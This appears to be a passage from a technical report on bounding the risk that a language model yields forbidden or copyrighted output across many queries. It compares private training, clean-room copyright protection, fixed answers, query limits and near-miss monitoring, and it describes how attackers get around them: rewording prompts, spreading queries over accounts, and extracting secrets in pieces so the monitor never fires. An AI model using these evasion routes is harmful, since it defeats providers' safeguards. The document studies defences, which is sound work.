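Differentially private training doesn't need a budget per query. The usual method limits how much any one example can change the model in each training step and then adds noise. The finished model's outputs are post-processing, so ε stays the same no matter how many queries an attacker makes, even if the attacker has the model's weights. This is a major advantage for a provider that publishes its weights, because it can't count or limit queries on other people's computers.

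The noise makes the model less accurate, and the method takes more memory and computing time than ordinary training. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani object that a provider who keeps the weights secret accepts these drawbacks to protect against an attacker who has the weights. The guarantee also covers only one trained model. If a provider retrains on the same data every month with ε = 5, basic composition gives a total ε of 60 after a year for someone who has queried every version.

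Cohen turns private training into a copyright guarantee he calls clean-room copyright protection. The name comes from a practice in which engineers build a compatible product from a description of what it should do, without seeing the original. For each copyrighted work, he imagines a clean room where the user works with a model trained without that work or anything derived from it. A user is β-blameless if the final result resembles the missing work, or any other copyrighted work absent from the training data, with probability at most β. The training is (κ, β)-clean if every β-blameless user copies any copyrighted work with probability at most κ when using the real model.

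By Cohen's Theorem 8.2, (ε, δ)-differentially private training is (κ, β)-clean whenever

κ ≥ (e^ε · N_D + 1) · β + N_D · δ.

N_D is the number of copyrighted works from which at least one item in the training data derives. The theorem requires a "golden" dataset, in which at most one item derives from each copyrighted work.

The proof has three steps:

- Removing everything that derives from one work changes the golden dataset by at most one item. By differential privacy, the real chance of copying that work is therefore at most e^ε · β + δ.
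- There are N_D works that the data could lead the user to copy. Adding up their chances gives at most N_D · (e^ε · β + δ).
- For all other copyrighted works, the real model already is a clean-room model, because nothing in the data derives from them. They add at most β.

The table shows how small β must be for Cohen's wedding toast (tolerated risk 10%) and bestselling novel (10⁻⁹), assuming δ = 0.

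| Training | Largest β for the toast | Largest β for the novel |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 5, N_D = 200,000 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| ε = 1, N_D = 20,000 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

For the first row, Cohen gives about 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹⁵. These are roughly what the formula gives without the factor e^ε, which is 148 at ε = 5, so they don't follow from his theorem. With a β of 10⁻⁶, the theorem would bound the risk of the toast at about 30, which is no limit because a probability can't exceed 1.

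Cohen conjectures that a conscientious user can achieve a β of about 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁹. If he is right, even the toast in the first row requires a β near the low end of that range, and the novel requires a smaller β than such a user can achieve in either row. He suggests that the novelist could do without the model. He also considers the factor N_D far too pessimistic, since a realistic picture of a bird will never resemble the Cat in the Hat. If only 100 of the 200,000 works could plausibly resemble the novel, the required β would rise to 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁴, but proving this would require further assumptions.

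The δ term can also make the guarantee useless. With 200,000 works and a δ of 10⁻⁶, it adds 0.2 to κ, which is twice the risk the wedding guest accepts.

Most importantly for long sessions, β describes the user's whole interaction with the model. Suppose each attempt in the clean room has a 10⁻¹² chance of producing an accidental copy that ends up in the user's work. After 1,000 attempts, β could be 10⁻⁹, and the bound on copying in the first row would be 0.03. After a million attempts, β could be 10⁻⁶, and the bound would again be about 30. Post-processing keeps ε constant, but it doesn't prevent β from growing with the number of attempts.

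Nobody, including the user, can check whether a user is blameless. Cohen therefore proposes that the provider pay for infringement if the copied work appears too often in the training data, which experts can check. He thinks a golden dataset of tens of thousands of items is feasible, though expensive. A dataset of that size is enough to fine-tune some models, but the guarantee then doesn't cover material copied from the original model's training data.

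The clean-room guarantee doesn't cover someone who sets out to copy a work they already have, because their β is close to 1. But private training still limits how well an attacker can extract something they don't know. Saha and colleagues prove that the chance of reconstructing a work is at most e^ε times the chance of guessing something similar without the model, plus δ. With ε = 5 and δ = 0, the bound for an unknown ten-digit phone number is 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, regardless of how many queries the attacker makes before guessing. If the attacker can test 1,000 numbers by calling them, the bound rises to 1.5 × 10⁻⁵.

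Saha and colleagues also allow up to N items to share a work's protected expression, as long as the training is private for groups of N items. For a poem in 500 documents, an ε of 0.01 per document gives an ε of 5 for the whole group. That might protect the poem, but such a small ε per document would probably keep the model from learning much. This approach is even less suited to dangerous instructions, because a model may be able to work them out from general chemistry, the kind of knowledge private training is designed to preserve.

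### Giving each prompt one fixed answer

If a provider always gives the same answer to the same prompt, attackers can't get new draws by resending it. The provider can do this by storing the first answer to each prompt, or by using the prompt and a secret key to generate the random numbers for sampling.

An attacker can get around fixed answers by rewording the prompt. If a request has nine places where either of two words fits, it has 512 versions, and each gets its own draw. Adding an irrelevant sentence works just as well. Some wordings are also much riskier than others, as Angell and colleagues found with ordinary paraphrases. Fixed answers therefore limit an attacker to one draw per distinct prompt, which is a small obstacle for an attacker who can generate prompts with a script.

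The protection is much stronger if users can choose from only a limited number of prompts. A bank's help service might match every message to one of 1,000 standard questions. With u = 10⁻⁵, the session risk is at most 1%, however many messages the attacker sends. The bank could also have someone read all 1,000 answers in advance. A general chatbot can't match messages to a fixed list without confusing questions that differ in one important word, such as whether a medicine is safe for adults or for children.

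Greedy decoding also gives fixed answers, but a per-query guarantee for sampled answers doesn't apply to it. Suppose a forbidden answer has ten tokens, each with a probability of 60%. Sampling produces it only 0.6% of the time, while greedy decoding produces it every time. Greedy decoding also tends to make long texts repetitive. Sampling with a secret key avoids both problems, as long as attackers can't learn the key or predict the draws for new prompts from earlier ones.

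If each prompt always gets the same answer, honest users can't ask again for a different one. If that answer contains something forbidden, everyone who sends the prompt will get it, and an attacker can post the prompt online. But the provider can also reproduce the failure, find its cause and block the answer for everyone.

### Limiting queries and stopping after near misses

A query limit lets the provider set T in u = r/T. Without a proven u, the limit guarantees nothing, because even the first query might succeed.

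The limit has to cover all of an attacker's accounts together. Linking accounts requires some form of identification, which takes some privacy from honest users and excludes people who can't provide it. A provider can instead limit how often the whole service answers questions about one sensitive subject, as Wu and colleagues do with their documents. This works against an attacker with many accounts, but a few people can then use up the allowance for everyone.

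Monitoring can stop an attacker earlier than a fixed limit would. Suppose that 0.1% of an attacker's queries succeed, 2% are near misses, and the provider closes the account after three near misses. There are 20 near misses for every success, so the attacker's chance of at least one success before the account closes is 1 − (20/21)³, or 13.6%. To have a 99% chance of at least one success, the attacker would need 32 accounts under this rule, instead of about 4,600 queries on a single account without it.

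This works only if near misses usually come before a success. A model that has memorised a picture may produce either an exact copy or something unrelated, with little in between. An attacker who collects a secret in tiny pieces might also never cause a near miss, although a limit on total queries would still slow the attack. Closing an account immediately also reveals to the attacker that the last answer was close. Delaying the closure makes this harder to infer but gives the attacker more queries.

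False alarms can be a problem because honest users also send many queries. If the monitor wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, an honest user who sends 1,000 queries in a month has an 8% chance of at least three false alarms. If it wrongly flags one in 10,000, the chance falls to 0.016%.

Shared accounts need different treatment. An office of 50 people who each send 1,000 queries a month would trigger five false alarms a month on average, even at the lower rate, and would reach the limit of three in 88% of months. One careless or malicious employee could also get everyone else locked out. The provider could count each employee separately, but it would then rely on the company to identify them. Human review before each closure would reduce the harm to honest users, but it costs money and requires someone to read their conversations.

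### What each option assumes and bounds

| Option | What it assumes | What it bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Per-query bound of r/T | The bound holds for every query after any earlier answers, and the session has at most T queries | Chance of at least one forbidden answer: at most r |
| Privacy budget with a filter | Every answer is differentially private, and all access to the data counts towards one budget | How much one item can affect anything computed from all the answers |
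| Private prediction | The same, with a charge for every token | The same, until the budget runs out |
| Differentially private training | The protected material is in one item, or in a group small enough for the guarantee to cover | How much that material can affect the results of any number of queries to one trained model |
| Clean-room protection | Private training, a golden dataset and a user who is β-blameless over the whole session | Chance that the user's result copies a protected work: at most (e^ε · N_D + 1) · β + N_D · δ |
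| Fixed answers | A bound u for each prompt, and draws that attackers can't predict | Chance of at least one forbidden answer: at most u times the number of different prompts |
| Query limit | A bound u for each query, and a limit that covers all the attacker's accounts | Chance of at least one forbidden answer: at most u times the limit |
| Stopping after near misses | Near misses usually come before a success, and the monitor recognises them | Nothing without known rates of successes and near misses |
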